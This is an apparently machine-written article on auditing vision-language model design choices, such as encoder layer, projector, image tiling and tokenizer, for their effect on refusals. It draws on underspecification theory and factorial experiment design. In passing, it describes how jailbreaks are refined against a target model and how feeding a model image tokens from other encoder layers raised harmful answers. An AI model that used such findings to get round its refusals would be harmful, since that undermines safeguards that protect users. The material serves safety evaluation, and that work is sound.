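# Auditing architectural defaults for their effect on AI safety behaviour

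## The design choices in question and how safety is measured

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and responds in text. Developers usually build one by joining an existing image network to an existing language model and training the combination. They also choose how large an image the system accepts, which layer of the image network it uses, how the image data is passed to the language model, and which rule splits the text into units. They usually judge these choices by capability benchmarks, such as the share of questions about pictures that the model answers correctly. They rarely compare how the choices affect safety behaviour, meaning what the model refuses to do and what a user can lead it to do.

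If two versions of a model differ in one such detail but score alike on capability benchmarks, do they also refuse the same harmful requests and answer the same harmless ones? How can a developer find out before releasing one of them?

### From photograph to answer

The simplest widely copied design is LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, treats it as a minimal template with an image encoder, a language model, and a small projector between them. The sizes below are for LLaVA-1.5, the revised version from *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023).

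Suppose a user uploads a 1,200-by-900-pixel photograph of the cupboard under a sink and asks which bottle contains bleach. The encoder accepts only squares of 336 by 336 pixels. According to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA-1.5 pads the image to a square and then shrinks it. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a LLaVA pipeline that crops the image to a square. This choice affects what the model can see. A central crop would remove 150 pixels from each side, including any bottles there, while padding would keep every bottle but make the print on the labels about a quarter smaller than cropping would.

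The encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. It divides the 336-pixel square into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels on a side, and represents each of the 576 patches as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through 24 layers, and each layer updates every vector using information from the others. Each layer's output has the same shape as its input, so a developer can take the vectors from any layer and the rest of the system will still run. LLaVA takes them from the second-to-last layer.

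The language model cannot use these vectors directly, so the projector converts them. In the original LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix W, which turned encoder features Z into H = WZ. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network instead. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) reports that each output vector holds 4,096 numbers when the language model is the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. The projector produces one output vector per patch, and these 576 image tokens take up places in the language model's input just as pieces of text do.

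The tokenizer splits the question into entries from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each entry with a number. The model then looks up a learned vector for each number. Tokenizers differ a good deal in where they split text. For example, one may keep "dogs" whole, while another may split it into "dog" and "s" (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, *TokSuite*, 2026). Vocabularies have also grown, from about 50,000 entries in GPT-2 to 128,000 in Llama 3 and 262,000 in Gemma 3, according to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026).

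If the question comes to 10 tokens, the language model receives 586 vectors in a row, image first, and writes its answer one token at a time. The probability of an answer y is a product over its tokens:

p(y | image, question) = ∏ p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, H, T)

Here H stands for the image tokens and T for the question tokens. H is the model's only source of information about this particular cupboard.

Small print on a label is often illegible at 336 pixels, so Liu and colleagues also tried cutting a larger image into tiles of the size the encoder expects. They encoded each tile separately and joined the results, adding a shrunken copy of the whole picture for context. LLaVA-NeXT, a successor, works similarly, and in the set-up of *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) one image uses up to five groups of 576 tokens, or 2,880 in total. InternVL3.5, a newer model with the same general design, divides each 448-pixel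 square into a 32 by 32 grid of tokens, then merges each block of four neighbouring tokens into one, which leaves 256 per square.

### What makes a choice a default

The developers could have chosen differently at every step of that route. An architectural default is a design choice that developers keep out of habit, because it came with reused code, or for a small benchmark gain, without testing its effect on safety. The term is neutral, since a default may well be the best option available.

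In 2022, Meta released OPT, a family of language models, as an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) describe the choice of tokenizer in one sentence, saying that they used GPT-2's. This was reasonable because they wanted to match GPT-3 and copied most of its other settings too. They also tested the finished models for stereotypes and toxic output, but every OPT model had the same tokenizer, so those tests could not show whether a different one would have changed the results. Altıntaş and colleagues say tokenizer design is "often treated as an afterthought" and list other cases of reuse, including MPT-7B-8k and the Pythia models, which both took their tokenizer from GPT-NeoX-20B.

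LLaVA's choice of encoder layer rested on a small measured difference. Liu and colleagues compared features from the last layer and the one before it on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The last layer gave 89.96% correct and the layer before it 90.92%, a gap of about 41 answers on a test set of 4,241 questions. Liu and colleagues guessed that the last layer holds more global and abstract properties of the image, and the earlier one more local detail. Developers of most later models still choose the layer by "empirical heuristics rather than systematic analysis", according to *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The InternVL series, for example, uses the last layer in some versions and the fourth from last in others. The paper's own experiments support LLaVA's choice over the other deep layers on capability, but none of this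 evidence concerns refusals.

Defaults also last because testing alternatives takes a lot of compute. The projector and the language model adapt to the layer they train on, so comparing layers fairly requires a separate training run for each. Chen and colleagues did this for all 24 layers, but with a small language model of 1.4 billion parameters, and each run took about ten hours on four GPUs.

| Choice | Setting in LLaVA-1.5 | Other settings in use |
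|---|---|---|
| Encoder layer | Next to last of 24 | Last, or fourth from last (InternVL) |
| Projector | Two-layer network, one token per patch | Merging of neighbouring tokens (InternVL3.5) |
| Image size and tiling | One 336-pixel square | Up to five groups of 576 tokens (LLaVA-NeXT) |
| Tokenizer | The one that comes with Vicuna | Larger vocabularies (Llama 3, Gemma 3) |

### How a model learns to refuse

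Pretraining on large amounts of text doesn't specifically train a language model to refuse requests. Refusals come mostly from later training, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts paired with the responses they want, including refusals of harmful requests, and train the model to reproduce those responses.

Preference training follows. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the version that Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) set out in *Layer-wise Alignment*, a separate reward model learns from these pairs to give each response a score r, by minimising the loss

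−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Say the annotators preferred a refusal to a harmful answer. If the reward model scores the refusal 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13; if it scores the refusal 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The language model then writes responses of its own, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (here proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts it towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model that came out of the supervised step. Another common method, direct preference optimisation, does without the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves.

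In the training that Bachu and colleagues describe as standard, the encoder and projector stay frozen, and the language model receives image tokens only from the encoder's second-to-last layer. The rewards therefore directly shape its responses only to the vectors that this layer and projector produce. Refusals carry over to other vectors only as far as the model generalises. Bachu and colleagues found that harmful answers became more likely when the same trained model was given image tokens from an earlier encoder layer.

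LLaVA's training also shows this dependence. The first stage trains only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. The second trains the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. The encoder stays frozen in both stages. Neither stage is designed to teach refusals, so LLaVA's tendency to refuse presumably comes mostly from its language model, Vicuna, which had previously been trained only on text.

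A developer who changes the layer and then repeats all the training, including safety training, is in a better position because the model then learns to refuse in its new configuration, though it may not learn this as well as the original did. The same training procedure can produce models that perform alike on ordinary tests but differ elsewhere, which researchers call underspecification.

Some evidence suggests that architecture affects safety behaviour less than training does. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open language models and found that refusal behaviour was more similar within families such as Llama and Qwen than between them, across several generations and sizes. They take this as a sign that post-training objectives shape safety behaviour more than architecture does. That may be right, but the comparison cannot isolate architecture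 because model families also differ in data, tokenizer and training method. With so few generations per family, the differences between Llama and Qwen were also not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for refusals of harmless requests, 0.14 for harmful compliance). Even so, a new layer or tokenizer will probably matter less than a new set of safety examples.

### Two error rates

A model can fail by answering what it should refuse or by refusing what it should answer. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. The benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Al Hasan and Biswas use the names "harmful compliance rate" and "over-refusal rate" for the same pair. They sort every response into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, which gives

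attack success rate = P(unsafe compliance | harmful request)

benign refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)

The safe compliance category exists because a model can respond to a harmful request without refusing or doing harm, for instance by explaining why a stereotype is false.

Improving one of the two rates in a model tends to worsen the other, because safety training partly teaches the model to react to surface features. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an ordinary programming question that contains an alarming verb. A model that refuses requests about killing more readily will also refuse this question more often.

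Suppose a test contains 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and the model gives a harmful answer to every harmful request it does not refuse. Version A refuses 80 of the harmful requests and 5 of the harmless ones, so its attack success rate is 20% and its benign refusal rate is 5%. Version B refuses 95 of the harmful requests and 25 of the harmless ones, so its rates are 5% and 25%. B's attack success rate is a quarter of A's, but B may just have a lower threshold for refusing and be no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. A version that refused 95 harmful requests and only 5 harmless ones would be a real improvement on A.

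Combining the two rates into one figure can hide the change completely. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports both refusal rates and adds an F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of harmful requests that the model refuses) and precision (the share of its refusals that are responses to harmful requests). The F1 score is 0.865 for version A and 0.864 for version B.

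A safeguard can make a model safer while adding few refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives results for the same model weights with and without the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives on the claude.ai site. With the prompt, the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 0.34%. Training data also affects this trade-off. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models refused many harmless requests after safety training that mixed in Alpaca, a general set of harmless instructions. Training with harmless examples built to resemble the harmful ones gave a better balance between safety and answering harmless requests.

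Between different models the pattern is less clear. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two rates across their 21 models (r = −0.032). On OR-Bench, a set of requests near the border between harmless and harmful, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless requests and complied harmfully with 0.30% of the toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B had a lower refusal rate (0.26%) and a higher harmful compliance rate (29.71%). Qwen-2.5-7B was low on both, at 0.80% and 0.16%, and Airavata-7B was high on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%. In contrast to the audit's overall result, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, report a strong link between safety and over-refusal across 24 models. The test items may explain part of the disagreement. SSP-Bench favours requests on which models differ, whereas several models in the audit had harmful compliance close to zero, which leaves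 little variation to correlate. Neither result predicts how the rates will differ between two variants of one model, so a developer has to measure both rates for each variant.

The numbers also depend on who grades the answers and which requests are tested. When Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge the same responses, the judges agreed well on refusals of harmless requests but much less on harmful compliance. Deniz and colleagues tested Gemma 3 models on newly written adversarial requests and found that safety fell from 93.8% in the smallest model to 85.5% in the largest. On older fixed benchmarks, where nearly every model scores near the top, the gap was 1.1 points. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike things or rely on measurements with low validity.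 A difference in rates between two variants of a model can therefore be attributed to the models only if both were tested with the same requests, the same number of attempts at each request and the same judge.

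## Why equal test scores can hide different behaviour

Two models can earn the same test score for different reasons, and they behave differently on inputs where those reasons lead to different outputs. The standard account of this problem is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020), later published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. It covers classifiers and risk predictors, so the idea needs some adjusting before it applies to refusals, which are a different sort of behaviour.

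### One score, many models

A training procedure takes examples from some distribution P and picks one model f out of the family F that the architecture allows. It looks for low risk, meaning a low average loss on a fresh example from P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Developers estimate this risk on held-out data, which is randomly sampled from the same source as the training data but not used in training. F* is the set of models in F whose risk is close to the lowest achievable. D'Amour and colleagues call a procedure underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on inputs unlike those in P. Developers then can't use the held-out score to choose between them, and which model the procedure returns depends on incidental details such as the random starting weights.

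Suppose a very small model is given two features of a request and must decide whether to refuse it. The first, x₁, is +1 if the user intends harm and −1 if not. The second, x₂, is +1 if the request contains an alarming verb such as "kill" and −1 if not. The training set has 500 harmful requests, all with an alarming verb, and 500 harmless ones, all without. A model that uses only intent and a model that uses only the verb both score 100% on this data and on any held-out sample like it. But if a harmless user asks how to kill a Python process, the intent model answers and the verb model refuses. The verb model also answers harmful requests that contain no alarming verb, so on a test made up entirely of those it would score 0%, while the intent model would score 100%.

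Training cannot determine how the model weights two features that always agree in the training data. Let the model compute s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and refuse when s is positive. Because x₁ = x₂ in every training example, s equals (w₁ + w₂)x₁, and the data determine only the sum of the weights. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adds the same amount to both weights at each step, so the difference between them keeps its random starting value. Suppose the targets are +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, which makes the ideal sum 1. A run that starts at (0.3, 0.1) ends at (0.6, 0.4), and a run that starts at (0.1, 0.3) ends at (0.4, 0.6). Both fit the training data perfectly. On the Python question, where x₁ = −1 and x₂ = +1, the first model gives s = −0.2 and answers, while the second gives s = +0.2 and refuses.

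Real data usually include some examples on which the two features disagree, but there may be too few to noticeably affect test scores. If the intent model and the verb model give different answers on one request in a thousand, their accuracies differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a held-out test of 1,000 requests will contain about one such request.

D'Amour and colleagues give a similar example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.5 per day with five infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.3, and so does a rate of 0.4 with ten infectious days. Both pairs fit early case counts equally well. But in the standard model, the infected share of the population peaks at 23% in the first case and 40% in the second. With other starting values for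 D, the fitted models gave peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

### When the training data is at fault

Many failures have a different cause, which D'Amour and colleagues call structural, where the training data rewards the wrong behaviour. One of their examples is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information from the doctor's examination that the photograph alone did not, so the most accurate model on that data had to use them. In the toy example, the equivalent would be annotators marking a refusal as correct for every request containing "kill". Any model that learned its task well would then refuse the Python question.

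To distinguish a structural cause from underspecification, a developer can train several copies of the model and give them all a stress test, an evaluation that checks a requirement ordinary held-out tests do not. Suppose five copies each score 90% on held-out data. If they all fall to about 60% on the stress test, the cause is probably structural, and even a large uniform drop like this is not evidence of underspecification. If their scores instead range from 45% to 75%, the training procedure has not determined the behaviour.

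The spread must also be larger than chance would produce on a test of that size, and it must not simply follow small differences in the held-out score. If the copies with slightly better held-out scores also do best under stress, the copies were not really equivalent.

The remedies differ too. Fixing a structural failure requires different data and may reduce held-out accuracy. With underspecification, F* may already contain a model that behaves well, but the developer needs another criterion to find it.

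### Case studies from 2020

D'Amour and colleagues looked for this spread in systems that were current at the time. In one study, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, that differed only in the seed, which fixes the random choices in a training run. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% correct with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. When the team heavily pixelated the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, so copies two standard deviations either side of the average would score about 15% and 25%. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the altered images. The spread also depended heavily on the type of alteration, and for changes in brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

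The medical results are weaker but support the same conclusion. The team fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Performance varied more across copies on the new camera than on the standard test (one-sided p = 0.007). Two copies gave about equally well calibrated risk estimates on the familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one. In a parallel study of skin conditions, accuracy for one skin type varied more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), while the variation for three others was consistent with chance.

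For language, the researchers trained the text model BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave 100 models per task. On one task, rating how similar two sentences are, all the models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The stress test measured how much more similar a model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and checked whether this gap followed the actual share of women in each profession. That correlation ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others. On a separate test of stereotypes, the five versions of BERT differed by 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, architecture and training data.

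The closest example to an architectural default comes from genetics. Predictors of traits such as eye pressure use many genetic variants that are nearly duplicates of each other, so researchers sort them into clusters and keep one variant from each, usually by a standard rule in a widely used software tool. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors that differed in which variants they kept. The standard rule did slightly better than random choices on British test participants, but no better on participants from other backgrounds. Across all the predictors, the rank correlation between performance on British participants and performance on the others was only 0.135.

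Medical researchers still use the idea. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) examines a prostate cancer model for cases where predicted risk rises or falls contrary to clinical experience. Overall accuracy may not reveal this flaw.

### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians call the near-optimal set the Rashomon set. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) defines it as every model whose error on the data is within a tolerance ε of the best model's. When models in the set make different predictions about the same case, researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

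Suppose two models predict whether people will reoffend, and each is right about 700 people out of 1,000. They could agree on everyone, if they are wrong about the same 300 people, or disagree on as many as 600, if their errors don't overlap. The ResNet-50 copies fell between these extremes. Despite nearly equal accuracy, any two of them disagreed on about 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and on 51% of the photographs in ObjectNet, a set that shows objects in unusual positions and settings.

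Nobody can list the full Rashomon set of a neural network, so researchers usually train one architecture many times and keep the near-optimal models. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this collection the empirical Rashomon set. It includes only the models those runs happen to reach, so it tends to understate the variety of near-optimal models.

Most of this work concerns predictions about individuals. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) argues that the definition of multiplicity should include any difference in behaviour with real consequences, which would include differences in refusals. It found that only about 24% of the papers it reviewed went beyond conflicting predictions and explanations. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) uses "procedural multiplicity" for different choices made while building a model, which would cover the choice of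 an encoder layer or a tokenizer. Multiplicity can also be useful. Some researchers search the Rashomon set for a model that discriminates less at the same accuracy, and a developer could pick the safer of two equally capable variants.

### From classifiers to refusals

Applying this idea to the safety behaviour of a vision-language model changes several things, starting with what the score means. A classifier's held-out test is a random sample from the training distribution, so a good result is evidence that the classifier will do well on future data from the same source. A capability benchmark, such as a set of school science questions, is instead put together for a particular purpose, and it may resemble the training data closely or hardly at all. Equal benchmark scores are therefore weaker evidence than equal held-out accuracy that two models will perform equally well, even in ordinary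 use.

It is also harder to show that two variants are equally good when a model has many abilities. One variant may read text in images better than the other but count objects worse, leaving their average scores the same. If that variant also follows more harmful instructions written in images, the reason may be that it is better at reading them. That would still be a real safety difference, but the variants were not equally good at reading text, which is the ability that mattered here.

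In D'Amour and colleagues' definition, the procedure has many possible results even when the architecture and training data stay fixed, whereas changing the architecture changes the family F itself. The argument still applies if the developer's choice of architecture counts as part of the procedure. A developer who picks between two layers on benchmark score alone has no information about refusals, much as if they were picking a random seed.

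Direct evidence for this extension is limited, because almost all the deep-learning case studies varied only the seed. The exception was a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. The team trained it with three types of recurrent unit, the component that carries information from one time step to the next, and five seeds for each. All 15 models scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the main accuracy measure. The stress test shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Accuracy fell and varied more between models, and how much a model relied on these signals depended on both the recurrent unit and the seed. D'Amour and colleagues conjecture that varying more design choices would reveal a much larger set of equivalent models.

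A developer who trains a model on refusals and checks them before release uses information that a capability benchmark lacks. This rules out some of the models that would otherwise count as equally good, but it does not determine how the model behaves on harmful requests unlike those in its safety training.

### The case that ordinary accuracy is enough

The main objection to all this is that performance on unfamiliar data often follows ordinary accuracy very closely. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 image models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and tested them on both familiar and shifted data. The results mostly fell along a line:

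Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line explained 99.6% of the variance between ImageNet and a newly collected version of its test set, and 98.4% between older and newer satellite images. Changing the architecture, the training time or the amount of data moved a model along the line but rarely off it. Where this holds, a developer can pick the model with the best ordinary test score and expect it to score best on the other data too.

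The objection is largely right for naturally collected images, and D'Amour and colleagues' results are compatible with it. Their ResNet-50 copies' scores on ObjectNet had a standard deviation of just 0.2 points. A nearly perfect trend across thousands of models, from very weak to very strong, can also be of little use for ranking a few models with almost identical scores.

Miller and colleagues also report clear exceptions. In one task, detecting tumours in tissue slides, models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The variation remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs, so random seeds alone cannot explain it. The fit also depended on the kind of noise, with the line explaining 44% of the variance for ordinary random noise and 93% for noise that matched the statistical structure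 of the images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that mislabelled data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data.

For safety, the most important exception is a shift chosen by an adversary. Miller and colleagues prove, for a simple linear setting, that the trend appears when the data shift in a direction chosen independently of the models. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given classifier's weights, so the shift affects all classifiers in much the same way. The proof fails if someone picks the direction after studying the models. D'Amour and colleagues analyse such a case with two random networks that have the same error before the shift. A small shift aimed at one of them roughly triples its error and barely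 affects the other. Attackers often develop jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals, in this way, by keeping whatever wording works on the model they are attacking.

### Which safety measures can still vary

A second objection is that safety benchmarks may mostly measure capability. If so, two equally capable variants should score about the same on them, and a separate audit would add little. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined a dozen capability benchmarks into a single score for each of 26 chat models and correlated it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability.

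The table gives some of their rank correlations, with all scores set so that higher means safer. The last column uses each correlation ρ to estimate roughly how much of the full spread would remain among models of equal capability. The estimate is √(1 − ρ²), which assumes that scores follow a normal distribution.

| Safety measure | Correlation with capability | Spread left at equal capability |
|---|---|---|
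| ETHICS (recognising everyday moral norms) | 0.82 | 57% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 | 58% |
| Discrim-Eval (equal treatment in decisions) | 0.33 | 94% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 | 95% |
| Resisting jailbreaks refined by another model | −0.43 | 90% |
| Avoiding sycophancy (echoing the user's view) | −0.67 | 74% |
| Lacking hazardous biology knowledge | −0.88 | 48% |

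A strong negative correlation also ties a measure to capability. More capable models know more dangerous biology, so two variants of equal capability will probably know similar amounts. Their resistance to jailbreaks can differ much more. Even on ETHICS, more than half the spread remains after accounting for capability, so Ren and colleagues' result weakens the case for auditing some measures but doesn't remove it.

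Newer and larger studies have reached similar conclusions about refusals. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with each other. Refusal and over-refusal were the notable exceptions. Rankings on OR-Bench, which tests borderline harmless requests, matched those on other over-refusal tests far better than those on any group of capability tests in the study. The overall pattern held for models from before and after October 2024.

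Their result for bias seems to conflict with that of Ren and colleagues, who found low correlations for most bias tests. Much of the difference depends on which questions are included. BBQ, a common bias test, has ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that nobody can tell, and others where the text gives the answer. In Ren and colleagues' data, the correlation with capability was −0.37 for the ambiguous questions and 0.77 for the others. A developer therefore cannot assume from a measure's name that it is independent of capability.

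Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for a few underlying traits that could explain the results. One trait explained 47% of the variance between models. Three together explained 77%: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated (correlation 0.01), so a single safety score would not capture both. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so good performance on one kind of test went with poor performance on the other (correlations of about −0.7). This supports the trade-off that Deniz and colleagues found, and means that two equally capable variants could differ simply in how strict they are.

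Tests of models' behaviour, rather than their knowledge, also show a weak link with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's general quality rating and its tendency to avoid dangerous actions. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average score for avoiding harm was 0.09 lower.

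These correlations can be unstable when they are calculated from few models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a rank correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety measures across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation across 18 models was +0.02.

Like Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, these studies compare finished models and cannot isolate the effect of architecture. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B share an architecture, and in Wang and colleagues' data they scored 46.7% and 50.0% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Their safety scores on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model carries out, were 0.78 and 0.39. A gap that large between models with the same architecture must come mainly from training.

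## Choosing what to vary and checking that performance is equal

An audit starts with a list of the settings that nobody has tested for safety. The simplest way to compile one is to follow an input through the code, as with the photograph of the sink cupboard, and note each setting and where it came from. For LLaVA-1.5, the list would include padding or cropping, image size, encoder layer, projector, tokenizer and the numerical precision of the weights. Few developers have the resources to test every setting, so they need to rank them. A default should be near the top if the case for it is weak, it could plausibly affect what the model refuses, and a variant takes little compute to train.

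LLaVA's choice of encoder layer ranks high among the defaults worth varying. It was decided by a gain of 0.96 points on ScienceQA. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 90% interval for that gain runs from about −0.1 to 2.0 points, so the rejected layer may have been just as good. The choice could also plausibly affect safety behaviour, because any safety training shapes the model's responses only to vectors from the chosen layer. Building a variant requires some retraining, but no new language model.

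The choice of tokenizer often has an even weaker justification, because many developers reuse an existing one. The tokenizer could affect refusals if it splits a harmful word into pieces that never appeared together in the safety examples. But testing a different tokenizer is very expensive, so it ranks lower. Padding or cropping costs little to vary, but probably matters only for content near the edges of an image. These rankings are judgements, and the developer should write down the reasons for them before seeing any safety results.

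### Four kinds of comparison

The comparison that takes the least compute changes a setting on a finished model without further training. Bachu and colleagues did this when they gave a trained model image tokens from other encoder layers. This tests how robust the model is to a configuration it never trained on, which matters if users can change the setting themselves. But a developer who adopted the new layer would normally retrain the model, which might restore the refusals. Some settings, such as the type of projector or the tokenizer, can't be tested this way. A new type of projector has no trained weights, and a new tokenizer would make the model look up vectors for the wrong pieces of text.

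A second option is to retrain only the image-to-text stage. Every variant starts from the same image encoder and text-trained language model, and the developer repeats the training that connects them. This shows what the developer would have got by choosing differently. If the original model also had safety training with images, each variant needs that too. At the scale of Chen and colleagues' small model, each run takes about 40 GPU-hours.

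Retraining from scratch repeats all of the training, including the language model's pretraining. It captures effects that the cheaper kind misses, such as a tokenizer's influence on what the model learns from text. But few organisations can afford to do it more than a handful of times at full size.

Only retrained variants test underspecification, because switching one setting in a finished model creates a model that the training procedure could not have produced. The switch could sharply increase harmful answers even if properly trained variants would all behave alike.

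The fourth option is to compare models that other developers have already released. This needs no training, but released models differ in many ways at once. *SafeBench* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 vision-language models on 2,300 harmful requests, each pairing a text with a matching image. A jury of five language models discussed each response and voted on whether it was harmful. The team also used a smaller set of requests to test some of the language models these systems were built from.

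The safety of a language model does not determine the safety of the finished system built on it. Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-V 2.6 both use the language model Qwen2-7B, which on its own gave almost no harmful answers, yet their attack success rates on the full benchmark were 36.4% and 30.5%. InternVL-Chat, whose language model the team judged about as safe as Qwen2-7B, had a rate of 21.9%. Qwen-VL-Chat had the lowest rate of the four, 10.4%, although its language model was less safe than Qwen2-7B.

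Ying and colleagues attribute these differences to the way each developer trained its model. That may be right, but the models also have different image encoders and projectors, and the comparison cannot separate these causes. The models also differed in capability, with Qwen2-VL-7B outperforming MiniCPM-V 2.6 in general use, according to earlier work that the team cites. Comparisons like this are mainly useful for suggesting what to test.

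### Varying several choices together

Suppose a developer wants to test three image-side choices with two settings each: the encoder layer (next to last or last), the projector (keep every token or merge groups of four) and the image input (one square or several tiles). A full factorial design means training all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Because identical settings still produce somewhat different models, the developer trains each combination with three seeds. That makes 24 runs, or 960 GPU-hours if each run takes 40 GPU-hours, as in Chen and colleagues' work.

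The table gives invented attack success rates for the eight combinations. In this example, tiles make small written instructions legible and raise the rate from 20% to 32%, but only if the projector keeps every token. The encoder layer has no effect.

| Encoder layer | Projector | Image input | Attack success rate | In the half-fraction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to last | Keeps all tokens | One square | 20% | No |
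| Last | Keeps all tokens | One square | 20% | Yes |
| Next to last | Merges tokens | One square | 20% | Yes |
| Last | Merges tokens | One square | 20% | No |
| Next to last | Keeps all tokens | Tiles | 32% | Yes |
| Last | Keeps all tokens | Tiles | 32% | No |
| Next to last | Merges tokens | Tiles | 20% | No |
| Last | Merges tokens | Tiles | 20% | Yes |

The main effect of a choice is the difference between the average of the four combinations with one setting and the average of the four with the other. For the encoder layer both averages are 23%, so the main effect is zero. For tiles the average is 26% with them and 20% without, a main effect of 6 points. Those 6 points are themselves an average, because tiles add 12 points with one projector and none with the other. This is called an interaction, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on another. The design is efficient because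 every main effect uses all 24 runs, 12 for each setting.

Many developers instead change one thing at a time, training the default and three variants with a single change each, which takes 12 runs with three seeds. In the example, this would reveal the 12-point effect of tiles but not that merging tokens removes it. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) gives this limitation as its reason for using a factorial design to test the components of a coding agent.

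A half-fraction also takes 12 runs, using only the four combinations marked in the last column. In the two marked combinations with the last layer, the projector and the image input are either both at their default or both changed, while in the two with the next-to-last layer, exactly one of them is changed. The layer's effect is therefore confounded with the interaction between projector and image input, meaning that the same comparison measures both and the data cannot separate them. Here the averages are 20% for the last layer and 26% for the next to last, so the layer appears to have a considerable effect when it has none. Each of the other two main effects is confounded with an interaction in the same way.

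More seeds would not help, because they would repeat the same four combinations. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a remedy for a similar design, which is to run the other half of the combinations. In the example, the other half shows an effect of the same size in the opposite direction, so the two cancel out.

If the budget allows 24 runs, auditors can add a fourth choice, such as padding or cropping, without more runs. A half-fraction of four choices has eight combinations. Its main effects are not confounded with two-way interactions, although some of those interactions are confounded with each other.

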